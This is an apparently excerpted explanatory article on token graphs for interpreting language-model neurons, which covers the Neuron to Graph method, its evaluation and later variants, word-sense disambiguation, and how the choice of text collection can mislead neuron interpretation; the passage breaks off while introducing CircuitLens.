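# Token graphs for interpreting neurons and word-sense disambiguation in language models

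## Neurons, ambiguous words and what a token graph records

A token graph is a diagram of how one neuron in a language model responds to text. Its nodes are tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model takes in and predicts. Its edges show how tokens together affect the neuron's activation, a number that the neuron produces at every position in the text. For example, if a neuron fires (has a large activation) on the word "bank", its graph would have a node for "bank", perhaps with an edge from "loan" that raises the activation and an edge from "river" that lowers it. Most people would guess from this graph that the neuron is related to financial banks. Using the surrounding words to work out which kind of bank is meant is an example of word-sense disambiguation, an old problem in computational linguistics. Token graphs offer a way to look for the parts of a model that help solve it.

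Token graphs belong to mechanistic interpretability, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Few methods produce a token graph directly. One that does is Neuron to Graph, which builds the graph from a neuron's activations on text. Most others produce lists of tokens with scores, which could be drawn as graphs but are usually left as lists.

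### How text reaches a neuron

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, by looking up a row in a table that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. In the simplest designs, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, it then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. From there on the model keeps one vector per position, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After $L$ layers, the residual stream at position $t$ is

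$$x_t^{(L)} = x_t^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(u_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}\right)$$

where $x_t^{(0)}$ is the embedding, $u_t^{(\ell)}$ is what the attention part of layer $\ell$ adds, and $m_t^{(\ell)}$ is what the feed-forward part adds. Because the whole thing is a sum, one can split a neuron's input into pieces and ask how much each piece contributes. Graphs built from weights depend on this. At the top of the stack, an unembedding matrix takes the dot product of the final vector with one vector per vocabulary token. The results are the logits, one score for each possible next token, and a softmax function converts them into probabilities.

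Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads, and one head adds to position $t$ the vector

$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

The attention weights $A_{ts}$ are positive numbers that sum to one. The head computes them for each text by comparing a "query" vector at position $t$ with a "key" vector at each position $s$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ are fixed after training. They determine what the head would copy from a given vector, and the attention weights determine how much of it reaches position $t$. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts of the computation are separable.

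The feed-forward part processes each position separately, so any effect of "loan" on a neuron at "bank" must have passed through an attention head, either in the neuron's own layer or in an earlier one. The condition $s \le t$ means that in a left-to-right model, only the current token and earlier ones can affect a neuron. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence in which someone walks along a pond and then notices trees "along the bank". Here "pond" can help disambiguate "bank" because it comes first. In "the bank approved the loan", "loan" comes after "bank", so a neuron at "bank" has the same activation as in any other sentence with the same opening. Bidirectional models such as BERT do not have this restriction.

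Before each attention and feed-forward part, the model normalises the vector by subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and offset. Researchers usually fold most of this into the neighbouring weights and drop it from the notation, as Barez and colleagues do. They cannot fold in the division, because the standard deviation varies from one position to the next. A calculation from weights alone therefore gives contributions only up to a scaling factor that depends on the text.

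### What a neuron computes

A feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, and a neuron is one of the hidden units in the middle. There are a lot of them: the original transformer had vectors of length 512 and 2,048 neurons in each layer. Write $x$ for the normalised residual stream at one position. A plain neuron computes

$$z = r \cdot x + b, \qquad a = f(z)$$

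and then adds the vector $a\,w$ to the residual stream at the same position. Here $r$ is the vector of read weights, $b$ is a constant called the bias, $z$ is the pre-activation, $a$ is the activation and $w$ is the vector of write weights. "Reading" is only a dot product, which is large when $x$ points in roughly the direction of $r$. The function $f$ might be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or one of its smooth relatives, GELU and Swish. Note that the text affects only the multiple $a$. The direction $w$ that the neuron writes in is always the same.

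Many recent models use gated neurons, which have two read vectors. With $g$ for the gate and $r$ for the second read vector, usually called the linear input, the activation is

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(g \cdot x)\,(r \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and the neuron again adds $a\,w$. (Biases are left out here; some models have none.) The Llama and OLMo models use this form, and Gemma uses the same one with GELU in place of Swish.

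Gating makes a neuron harder to describe. A ReLU neuron is either off or positive, so a list of the tokens with the highest activations covers the interesting cases. A gated neuron can have a large activation of either sign. If $g \cdot x$ is large and $r \cdot x$ is strongly negative, the neuron subtracts its write vector. Swish also dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so the activation is small and positive when both dot products are negative. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting gated neurons, collects example texts separately for each of the four sign combinations because the patterns can differ.

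Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of both $r$ and $w$ leaves a gated neuron's behavior unchanged. But its activation changes sign, so a context token that used to raise the activation now lowers it. For these neurons, saying that a token raises or lowers the activation therefore means little without also giving the direction of the write vector.

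### Ambiguous words and ambiguous neurons

Polysemy and polysemanticity are often confused. Polysemy means that one word form has several meanings, or senses, while polysemanticity means that one neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated.

Linguists sometimes use "polysemy" only for related senses, such as the bank that lends money and the bank that stands on the corner, and "homonymy" for unrelated ones, such as the lender and the riverside. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook's appendix on word senses, use "polysemy" for any ambiguity of sense, and the term has that meaning here. The number of senses a word has is partly a matter of choice. Dictionaries tend to draw fine distinctions, and WordNet, the lexical database that most of this research relies on, lists eight senses for the noun "bass", including several for music and several for fish.

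Definitions of polysemanticity vary in strictness. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, describe it as activation for multiple, seemingly unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues require that the neuron have a large activation for each of two distinct concepts, and that changing those activations alter the model's behaviour in connection with both. Under this stricter definition, a list of the tokens on which a neuron fires can suggest polysemanticity but cannot establish it.

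The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but for many more at nearly right angles. A model with more features than neurons can represent each feature as one of these nearly perpendicular directions, with a little interference between features. Each feature then involves many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features. Superposition is a hypothesis and may not be the full explanation; Ait Hou and Hwa cite work in which polysemanticity arose even when there were enough dimensions. Many researchers have nonetheless found it convincing enough to set neurons aside in favour of sparse autoencoders, which are added networks that re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features from a much larger set.

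A neuron that fires on "bank" in both the lender and riverside senses counts as polysemantic on the usual measures, because the two senses are different concepts, and this is attributed to superposition. Ait Hou and Hwa object that the neuron may be responding to a single thing, the word form "bank", before the model has resolved the word's sense, so that polysemy in the text is mistaken for polysemanticity in the neuron. They call such neurons sense-blind, and they call a neuron sense-selective if its activation on a word differs strongly between the word's senses. The objection is much weaker for a neuron that fires on "lender" and "riverside", which have no word form in common.

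### How researchers score disambiguation

Word-sense disambiguation is the task of choosing the correct sense of a word in context from a fixed list of senses. Researchers score a system by running it on hand-labelled text and computing F1, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of labelled words it gets right. If the system answers every item, F1 equals accuracy. The obvious baseline is to always pick a word's most frequent sense, which Jurafsky and Martin call surprisingly strong. Word-in-Context is a simpler variant without a list of senses, in which the system decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

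Because that baseline is strong, a good overall score can hide poor performance on rarer senses. Navigli (2026), in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, reviews tests in which language models pick the right dictionary definition. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did about as well as the best purpose-built system on the standard test set, where a human annotator reached an F1 of 91.3. On a set of deliberately hard items, GPT-4o fell to 45.6, though newer models may well do better. When the models made mistakes, they tended to choose the more common meaning.

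These scores are for whole models. A single neuron does not choose a sense, so researchers have to test it indirectly. Ait Hou and Hwa train a small classifier to predict a word's sense from the activations of a group of neurons. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the sense, but that does not guarantee that the model uses it. They also look at whether the model predicts words that go with one sense of "bank" or the other, using "loan" and "account" for the financial sense and "river" and "shore" for the riverside sense. In this second test, "loan" and "river" are possible outputs of the model, whereas in the token graph at the start of this section they were part of its input.

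### Three questions about one neuron

That double role of "loan" shows why it helps to separate the questions a token graph might answer.

1. On which tokens does the neuron fire? These are the activating tokens, such as "bank".
2. Which other tokens in the text raise or lower the activation there? These are the context tokens, such as "loan" and "river".
3. What does the neuron do to the model's output? It might, for instance, make "account" a more probable next word.

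Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A sense-blind neuron could have "bank" as its only activating token and no strong edges from "loan" or "river". A sense-selective neuron could have both edges and still barely affect the output, because other neurons cancel what it writes or because later layers barely read it. The first two questions concern the read side of the neuron. The third concerns the write side, and the natural starting point is the dot product of $w$ with each token's unembedding vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) similarly sort earlier research on neurons into input-centred work, output-centred work, and a smaller body of work relating the two. Most token graphs are input-centred.

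Token graphs also differ from circuits, the other kind of graph common in this field. The nodes of a circuit are parts of the model, such as attention heads, or features inside it, and its edges represent information passing between them. The nodes of a token graph are words, and the graph omits the computation between "loan" and the neuron.

### What an edge stands for

In a token graph, an edge from "loan" to "bank" marked with a plus sign could arise in at least three ways, and these support different claims.

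The edge might record co-occurrence, meaning that "loan" appears in many of the texts on which the neuron fires most strongly at "bank". "Loan" may still have had no influence on the neuron, since texts about lending also contain "mortgage", "deposit" and "interest", and any of these could be making it fire. "Loan" may also appear near "bank" just as often when the neuron is inactive.

The edge might instead record a measured change. For example, a researcher might replace "loan" with another word in a text where it comes before "bank", run the model again and find that the activation at "bank" falls. This is evidence that "loan" affected the activation, at least in that text and compared with that replacement. Replacing "loan" with "river" is a different experiment from replacing it with "gift", because "river" could itself lower the activation. The edit doesn't show how the effect passed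 through the model.

Or the edge might be a product of weights, which requires no text at all. Elhage and colleagues observe that because layers communicate by adding to the residual stream, one can multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one and get a "virtual weight" that connects them directly. In the simplest case, with a plain neuron and one attention head in the first layer, the edge from "loan" has the strength

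$$r \cdot W_O W_V\, e_{\text{loan}}$$

where $e_{\text{loan}}$ is the embedding of "loan". Multiply this by the attention that "bank" pays to "loan" and, setting aside position and normalisation, the result is what "loan" contributes to the neuron's pre-activation through that head. (A later section works through the sum for "bank" with numbers.) The product describes a connection that the model could use. If the head never attends from "bank" to "loan", the connection carries nothing, however large the weight. A gated neuron needs two such products, one for each read vector, and a single number on an edge can't represent both.

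The three kinds of edge do not always match. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose write vector lies close to the unembedding vector for "again", while both of its read vectors point roughly the opposite way. When they ran the model on about 20 million tokens, 67.7% of the activations had a positive gate and a negative linear input, which makes the activation negative. The two read vectors are so similar that their dot products with the neuron's input would be expected to have the same sign in most texts, giving a positive activation. Texts in which "again" was a likely next word appeared mostly among the cases where both dot products were negative, which made up about 17% of the total.

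## Building a graph from a neuron's activations

Neuron to Graph, or N2G, builds a token graph by editing text and measuring how one neuron's activation changes. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the full account of the method. A shorter, slightly earlier paper, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), includes some settings that the full account omits. The idea seems to go back to Foote's hackathon report on pruning example texts, which appears in *results from the interpretability hackathon*.

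The graphs cover every neuron in a small left-to-right transformer with six layers of 3,072 neurons each, 18,432 in all. The model was trained on the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English writing and code. Its neurons use SoLU, an activation function that discourages many neurons in a layer from being active at once. Building all the graphs took about 48 hours on a single graphics card, or roughly nine seconds per neuron.

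### Cutting a text down to what the neuron needs

The raw material comes from Neuroscope, a public database that lists the 20 texts with the highest activations for each neuron. Each text is 1,024 tokens long. Foote and colleagues first find the token with the highest activation in each text, which they call the pivot. They delete the later tokens, which can't affect the pivot. Then they delete the earlier ones too, and put them back one at a time, from right to left, until the activation on the pivot is at least half of what it was in the full text. Writing $A(x)$ for the activation on the pivot in the full text $x$, pruning stops at the shortest piece $y$ for which

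$$\frac{A(y)}{A(x)} \ge 0.5$$

Neurons in later layers need much more context put back. This was measured by tracking the activation on the pivot as context was removed, averaged over 100 neurons in each layer. A single neuron's activation usually changes in jumps. One neuron in layer 4 (the layers run from 0 to 5) depended on the phrase "category: reptiles" and the token "idae", the ending of family names such as Gekkonidae. Its activation jumped whenever "idae" was put back into the text, which happened at various distances from the pivot.

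A pruned text is enough to make the neuron fire, but some of the tokens in it may be irrelevant. To find the ones that matter, the authors replace each token in turn with a padding token, a special filler with no meaning, and measure the activation again. If $y_{-k}$ is the pruned text with padding in place of token $k$, the importance of that token is

$$I_k = 1 - \frac{A(y_{-k})}{A(y)}$$

If the padding lowers the activation from 4 to 1, the token has an importance of 0.75. If the activation doesn't change, the importance is zero.

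This is the formula in the earlier paper. *Neuron to Graph* prints the fraction upside down, as $1 - A(y)/A(y_{-k})$, which gives $-3$ for the same fall from 4 to 1. With that formula, the most important tokens would get the lowest scores, and a token could score above 0.75 only if removing it more than quadrupled the activation. But *Neuron to Graph* explains a few lines later that a large fall marks a token as necessary context. The printed formula is therefore almost certainly a mistake, and anyone reimplementing the method should use the earlier one.

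Foote and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.75 worked well in the earlier paper. Any context token below the threshold counts as irrelevant, which is strict and can hide context that a neuron uses. Suppose a neuron's activation on "bank" is 1.0 with no context, 4.5 with only "deposit", 5.0 with only "loan", and 9.0 with both. Replacing "loan" with padding then gives it an importance of 0.5, and replacing "deposit" gives it an importance of 0.44. Both words fall below the threshold, so the graph would show a neuron that fires on "bank" whatever comes before it, and a sense-selective neuron would look sense-blind, in the terms of the previous section.

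N2G also cannot record a token that lowers the activation. If "river" lowers a neuron's activation, replacing it with padding makes the activation rise, so "river" gets a negative importance and N2G leaves it out of the graph. N2G could produce only the edge from "loan" in the hypothetical two-edge "bank" graph described earlier.

### Trying other words

The next step is to find other words that could replace the important context tokens. Each of these tokens is masked in turn, and DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, predicts likely words for the gap. Each new version of the text is run through the original model and kept if the pivot still has at least half the activation it had in the pruned text. Since the pivot may have only half as much activation in the pruned text as in the full text, a substitute can be kept with as little as a quarter of the original activation.

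Replacing a word with a padding token tests whether the neuron's activation depends on that word. But a padding token in the middle of a sentence is unusual input, which may itself cause some of the drop in activation. Substituting another word keeps the text closer to normal language and shows which other words activate the neuron. However, it only tests words that DistilBERT predicts are likely in that context, so it misses words that would activate the neuron but rarely fit the sentence.

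The running example is a neuron in layer 1 that responds to "everyone" and "except" together. According to the captions in both papers, it fires on "except" after words such as "everyone". One passage in the main text of *Neuron to Graph* reverses the order, but "everyone except" is more natural, so the captions are probably right. Suppose, with invented numbers, the neuron has an activation of 4.0 on "except" in "we invited everyone except Tom", and its highest activation on any text is 5.0.

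1. With "except" alone, the activation is 0.4, a tenth of the original. Putting "everyone" back raises it to 3.6, which is more than half, so pruning stops at "everyone except".
2. With padding in place of "everyone", the activation is 0.6. The importance of "everyone" is $1 - 0.6/3.6 = 0.83$, which passes the threshold.
3. DistilBERT now sees only a gap followed by "except". (A left-to-right helper would have nothing to go on here, which is one reason for choosing a bidirectional model.) It proposes "everything", "all" and "nothing", and the activations on "except" are 3.0, 2.8 and 1.2. The cut-off is half of 3.6, or 1.8, so "nothing" goes and the other two stay.

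The result is three short phrases, "everyone except", "everything except" and "all except", each with a measured activation.

### Storing the phrases and predicting from them

N2G stores the phrases backwards in a trie, a tree in which sequences with the same beginning share a branch. The activating token comes first, followed by the context from nearest to furthest. Important context tokens get their own nodes, and unimportant ones become "ignore" nodes, which match any token. Each path ends with the phrase's activation divided by the highest activation observed for the neuron. In the example, the node for "except" has three branches, which end in 0.72 for "everyone", 0.60 for "everything" and 0.56 for "all".

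The trie can then predict the neuron's activation on new text. At each token, the program looks for a matching node at the top of the trie. If it finds one, it moves back through the text and down the trie until it reaches the end of a path or fails to find a match. In "they liked all except one", it matches "except", then "all", and predicts 0.56. It predicts zero for every other token in the sentence. In "everyone there except Tom", it matches "except" but finds no branch labelled "there", so it predicts zero, even though the real neuron may well fire. An ignore node between "except" and "everyone" would have allowed a match, but that path exists only if one of the example texts had exactly one token between those words.

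When several paths match, the earlier paper takes the value from the longest path, while *Neuron to Graph* takes the highest value. The longest-path rule seems better for capturing context, since it lets a more specific phrase with a weaker activation override a more general one.

### Why the picture is not the trie

The graph is drawn by removing the ignore nodes from the trie and then merging identical tokens within each layer. Activating tokens are red and context tokens are blue, with brighter shades for higher activation or importance. The drawing is much easier to read than the trie, but removing and merging nodes both lose information.

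Removing the ignore nodes discards information about the distance between tokens. The trie has separate paths for "everyone" directly before "except" and "everyone" four tokens earlier, but the two can look the same in the drawing. Foote and colleagues regard this as a useful abstraction in the "idae" case, where the distance varied and didn't seem to matter.

Merging is more of a problem, because it can create paths that were never in the data. Suppose a neuron's trie contains just two phrases, "ran out of" and "laughed out loud", with "of" and "loud" as the activating tokens:

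```
Trie:      ran     → out → of
           laughed → out → loud

Drawing:   ran ─────┐         ┌─→ of
                    ├─→ out ──┤
           laughed ─┘         └─→ loud
```

The trie has two separate nodes for "out", one under "of" and one under "loud". The drawing merges them because they are in the same layer, so a reader can trace "ran out loud" from left to right, even though no example text contained this phrase and no one measured the neuron on it. The trie keeps these nodes separate, so when the program is given "ran out loud", it goes from "loud" to "out", finds "ran" instead of "laughed", and predicts zero.

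One of the real graphs has the same shape. The earlier paper shows a neuron with what it calls a core token, "out". The neuron fires only when "out" is present, but it doesn't fire on "out" itself. In the graph, many different earlier tokens lead into "out", which leads to two activating tokens. The drawing doesn't show whether each earlier token goes with both activating tokens or only one.

A path in the trie represents a phrase that was found to activate the neuron strongly, with any token allowed in the ignored positions, but a path in the drawing may combine parts of two such phrases. The accuracy scores in both papers are for the trie.

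### How well the graphs predict

Foote and colleagues randomly split each neuron's 20 texts into ten for building the graph and ten for testing it. They count a neuron as firing on a token if its activation there is above half of its highest observed value. They score the graph's predictions by F1, which combines precision, the share of predicted firings that really happen, with recall, the share of real firings that the graph predicts.

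Two lookup tables built from the same ten texts serve as baselines for N2G. The token lookup stores each token with its highest activation, ignoring context, so it catches most firings but gives many false alarms. The five-token lookup also requires the five preceding tokens to match exactly, so it rarely gives a false alarm but misses most firings.

| Layer | N2G precision | N2G recall | N2G F1 | Token lookup F1 | Five-token lookup F1 |
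|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

These are averages over all the neurons in a layer. F1 was computed for each neuron before averaging, so the F1 column doesn't follow exactly from the other two. N2G has the best F1 in every layer. In the early layers, its recall is close to the token lookup's (0.84 against 0.89 in layer 0), and its precision is much better. But the five-token lookup is far more precise than N2G, at 0.97 in layer 0 and 0.86 in layer 5, which suggests that the graphs often leave out context that affects whether the neuron fires. In layer 5, more than 60% of N2G's predicted firings are wrong on average.

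The paper attributes the decline across layers to more complex behaviour in later neurons. Early neurons tend to respond to a few specific tokens in narrow contexts, and later ones to more abstract ideas that many different words can express. The ten texts used to build each graph cover only a small part of that range, and since the trie matches exact tokens, it can't generalise from "mortgage" to "loan" unless DistilBERT suggested "loan". The recall of the token lookup also declines somewhat, from 0.89 to 0.81, because some of the tokens that activate the neuron in the test texts never did so in those ten texts.

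The recall of the five-token lookup fits this account less neatly, because it doubles from 0.13 in layer 0 to 0.26 in layer 5. Foote and colleagues suggest that later neurons need longer and more specific context. Another possibility is that the top 20 texts for some late neurons contain the same boilerplate, such as a software licence, which makes exact matches common. If so, N2G would also benefit from the repetition.

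### What the test leaves open

The texts used to build the graph and the texts used to test it both come from the neuron's 20 top-activating texts. Garde, Kran and Barez (2023) report in *DeepDecipher* that, for models trained on the Pile, Neuroscope searched 2 billion tokens to find these examples. Twenty texts of 1,024 tokens are about one hundred-thousandth of that. A good F1 score therefore shows that a graph built from ten of the neuron's strongest texts predicts its activations on the other ten, but gives little information about its weaker activations, which a later section covers.

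It is also a poor measure of false alarms in ordinary text. Every test text contains at least one strong activation, so real firings are far more common in the test than in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires once in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, and its graph gives one false alarm in every 1,000. The graph would then give about 100 false alarms for every real firing. The earlier paper reports nearly perfect scores on tokens where the neuron doesn't fire, but it rounds them to two digits, which would hide an error rate of one in 1,000.

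The choice of model probably helped too. Foote and colleagues picked a SoLU model because its neurons are more likely to represent a single feature, and they acknowledge that N2G may capture less of the behaviour of neurons in typical transformers. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) notes that SoLU effectively pushed polysemanticity into other neurons and the normalisation step, so it may have reduced the problem less than it appears to. The 2023 papers give no scores for models with ReLU, GELU or gated neurons. The method would have to change for gated neurons, because their large negative activations would never be among the 20 highest.

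### What the authors found in the graphs

Some graphs consist of disconnected subgraphs. One neuron's graph has three, for the Dutch phrase "de betrokken", the English "a fun, over the top" and the Swedish "kollegers berättigade". Foote and colleagues take this as a sign of polysemanticity and suggest that such graphs could make polysemantic neurons easier to interpret, though they say this needs more experiments. Subgraphs are disconnected only if they share no token within a layer of the trie, so a common word like "the" could connect two unrelated behaviours.

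The graphs are also easy to search. A search for graphs in which the same token appears both as context and as an activating token turned up many neurons that fire on repeated tokens. One of them responds to a wide range of apparently unrelated tokens, as long as they belong to a repeated sequence such as "ab…ab". This resembles the behaviour of induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current sequence and make its continuation more probable. This neuron is probably the most interesting find in the paper, but it also exposes a weakness of token graphs. The neuron seems to follow a rule about repetition, while its graph can only list the repeated tokens that were in the examples. The graph would therefore fail on a new pair of tokens, and readers have to infer the rule themselves.

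Searching also turned up neurons for programming syntax, including layer 2 neurons for import statements in Go and Python and a layer 4 neuron that responds to imports of widely used Python packages. The authors suggest, but did not test, that a neuron like the last one could combine earlier neurons that each respond to a single package. In the earlier paper, they say that N2G seems to work better for syntactic neurons than for semantic ones, as one would expect from exact matching.

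The paper also compares every pair of neurons, about 170 million pairs, and finds 60 whose context tokens and activating tokens each overlap by more than 90%. In one pair, a neuron in layer 1 and another in layer 4 have identical graphs. To explain the overlap, the paper suggests that superposition may spread a feature over several neurons, or that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, may favor keeping a spare copy of an important feature.

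The paper's claim that the two neurons with identical graphs behave identically goes further than the evidence. The average F1 score in layer 4 is 0.38, so two neurons there could have the same graph and still differ on a lot of text. The overlap measure compares lists of tokens without checking which context goes with which activating token. The graphs also cover only what activates a neuron, so the two neurons could still have different effects on the model's output.

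### Later versions, up to 2026

Several groups have since used N2G, though only one seems to have changed the algorithm much. Garde and colleagues put the graphs for the six-layer model on a searchable public website and planned to add graphs for the other 24 models on the site. A search for "hello" returned seven neurons and a search for "hola" returned none, which they link to the English filtering of the training text. The search covers only tokens that appear in a graph, so some neuron may still respond weakly to "hola".

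*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupre la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) contains the main revision of N2G, which it applies to the features of sparse autoencoders instead of to neurons. Gao and colleagues needed a way to catch overly broad explanations that takes little compute. For example, if a feature fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", an explanation that covers every "stop" gets a high score under a method that mostly rewards recall. Their version of N2G again finds the shortest stretch of text that keeps at least half the activation, and turns a position into a wildcard if padding can replace its token. It also inserts a padding token at the start of the text to check whether absolute position matters, which the original method does not test.

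The most useful change Gao and colleagues make is to build each graph from a random sample of up to 16 texts where the feature is active at all. They measure recall on another 16. They also replace the true feature activations in GPT-2 small with values from the trie and measure how well the model still predicts the next token. The model predicts better with these values than with values from explanations based only on pairs of adjacent tokens. Even so, they describe N2G as "only able to capture very simple patterns" and say they used it because it took little compute.

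Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, use N2G for features that describe a whole step of a model's reasoning. They trained three versions of their autoencoder, with different limits on how active the features can be. The loosest limit gave an F1 of 79 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 76 on programming problems. The tightest gave 53 and 37. They conclude that under the tight limit, each feature has to represent several unrelated ideas. This may be right, but some of the difference could arise because a looser limit makes features active more often, and Gao and colleagues point out that features which are active very often are trivially easy for N2G to explain.

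Foote's follow-up addresses the problem of exact matching, and the graph is no longer its main result. For each example text, Foote multiplies a neuron's input vector by the neuron's read weights, entry by entry. The products add up to the pre-activation, apart from the bias, but Foote keeps them separate. Texts with similar products go into the same cluster, even if they have no words in common. On GPT-2 small, this gave tighter and better separated clusters than comparing the input vectors alone. The method shows which texts excite the neuron for similar reasons but not which context tokens were responsible, so the accompanying website still uses N2G's importance scores to identify those tokens.

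The newest method, in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026), is quite different. It builds one graph for each of 2,048 sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small. The nodes are the 30 most frequent tokens near the feature's stronger activations, and an edge joins two tokens that occur together there at least three times. No one edits the text, so the edges record only co-occurrence. The windows are centred on the activation, so they include later tokens that can't have affected it. The paper uses the graphs to sort features into families, such as punctuation or code, and doesn't claim to explain individual features. Plain token counts sorted the features better overall, placing 85% of them in a cluster that matched their type, compared with 76% for the graphs.

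## What the strongest examples leave out

Neuron to Graph builds and tests each graph on a neuron's strongest texts from one collection, so we can't tell from its scores whether another collection would give a very different graph. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much the choice of collection can matter.

### One neuron and four collections of text

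They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT. The sentences came from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random part of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the final-layer vector of a special token at the start, a vector researchers often use as a summary of the sentence. They call each of the vector's 768 entries a neuron, but these are entries of the residual stream, not neurons in the sense used so far.

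Neuron 221 is the paper's main example. In the Quora collection, the sentences that activated it most were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Someone who looked at only one of these collections would have had a clear explanation of the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

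Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, though there were only 25 of these, and in 14% of the random ones, so the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences. But the patterns changed with the collection the sentences came from, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Random directions in the vector space produced patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of their sets. A consistent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

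Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together. The top examples for any direction come from the edge of the collection, where similar sentences are likely to cluster. Annotators can then see a pattern in those examples even if it has nothing to do with the direction. In the Quora collection, the most unusual 1% of sentences supplied 48% of all top examples, although the illusion persisted without those sentences. The annotators also differed a lot in how readily they saw patterns.

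Some of BERT's neurons seem to track particular tokens in all four text collections tested. Each neuron's activations were divided into fifths, and the tokens in each fifth were counted. Within a single collection, a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from the lowest fifth to the highest for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The trend was steady in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, but most of the trends found in any one collection did not hold in all four.

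The study did not test feed-forward neurons, which there is more reason to expect to be meaningful than a random direction because they have their own nonlinear function. But the choice of text matters for them too. A graph built from financial news might have an edge from "loan" to "bank" but not show how the neuron responds to fishing reports. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of methods that describe neurons and features in words, lists the text each method used. Three groups described neurons in Llama 3.1 8B using different sources: the Pile, a cleaned web crawl called C4, and a mix of chat logs and web pages. If their descriptions of a neuron differ, the choice of text may be the reason.

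### Inputs that no collection contains

Using several collections helps, but a neuron may also respond to combinations of words that people rarely write. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, therefore computed inputs that strongly activate a neuron instead of searching text for them. They used a small recurrent network, an older design that processes words one at a time, and trained it on 566,435 image captions. One half of the network predicted the next word, and the other half predicted features of the image.

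A word can't be changed slightly, as the colour of a pixel can, so Poerner and colleagues begin with five positions, each containing a mixture of every word in the vocabulary. They repeatedly adjust the proportions in whatever direction raises the neuron's activation, while adding random noise and gradually forcing each mixture towards a single word. The result is a sequence of five real words.

Poerner and colleagues describe a neuron they call "race". The five words in the captions that activated it most strongly were "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The computed input, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", reached 13.32. (The odd spelling comes from the model's vocabulary.) Poerner and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to motorbike racing as well as horse racing. The caption search had missed the motorbike racing.

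This is a good example of a gap in a collection, but not of a neuron with two unrelated meanings. The "race" neuron is an output unit whose activation is the model's score for "race" as the next word. Horse races and motorbike races are races in the same sense of the word. The computed input also mentions both horses and motorbikes, so it doesn't show how much "motocycles" adds by itself. To find out, one would have to replace that word and measure the activation again, as Neuron to Graph does.

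Computed inputs can also show that some words in the top examples are irrelevant. For one neuron in the image half, the best caption phrase, "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", had an activation of 48.44. The computed input, "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", reached 64.46 without "a" or "and". Those words were probably in the phrase only because captions are mostly grammatical. But "fangs" has no obvious connection with pizza, so computed inputs can contain irrelevant words too.

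The method's main weakness is that its inputs are nonsense, and a neuron's response to nonsense may have little to do with its role in ordinary text. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) presents a way to search for prompts with both high activation and natural wording. It works on language model neurons and produces prompts that are only mildly unusual.

### Sampling the whole range of activations

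The strongest examples also leave out the neuron's weaker activations. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called CircuitLens. It applies to the features of a transcoder, an added network that imitates a feed-forward layer using sparse features. CircuitLens produces a written description, but one of its intermediate steps is close to a token graph.

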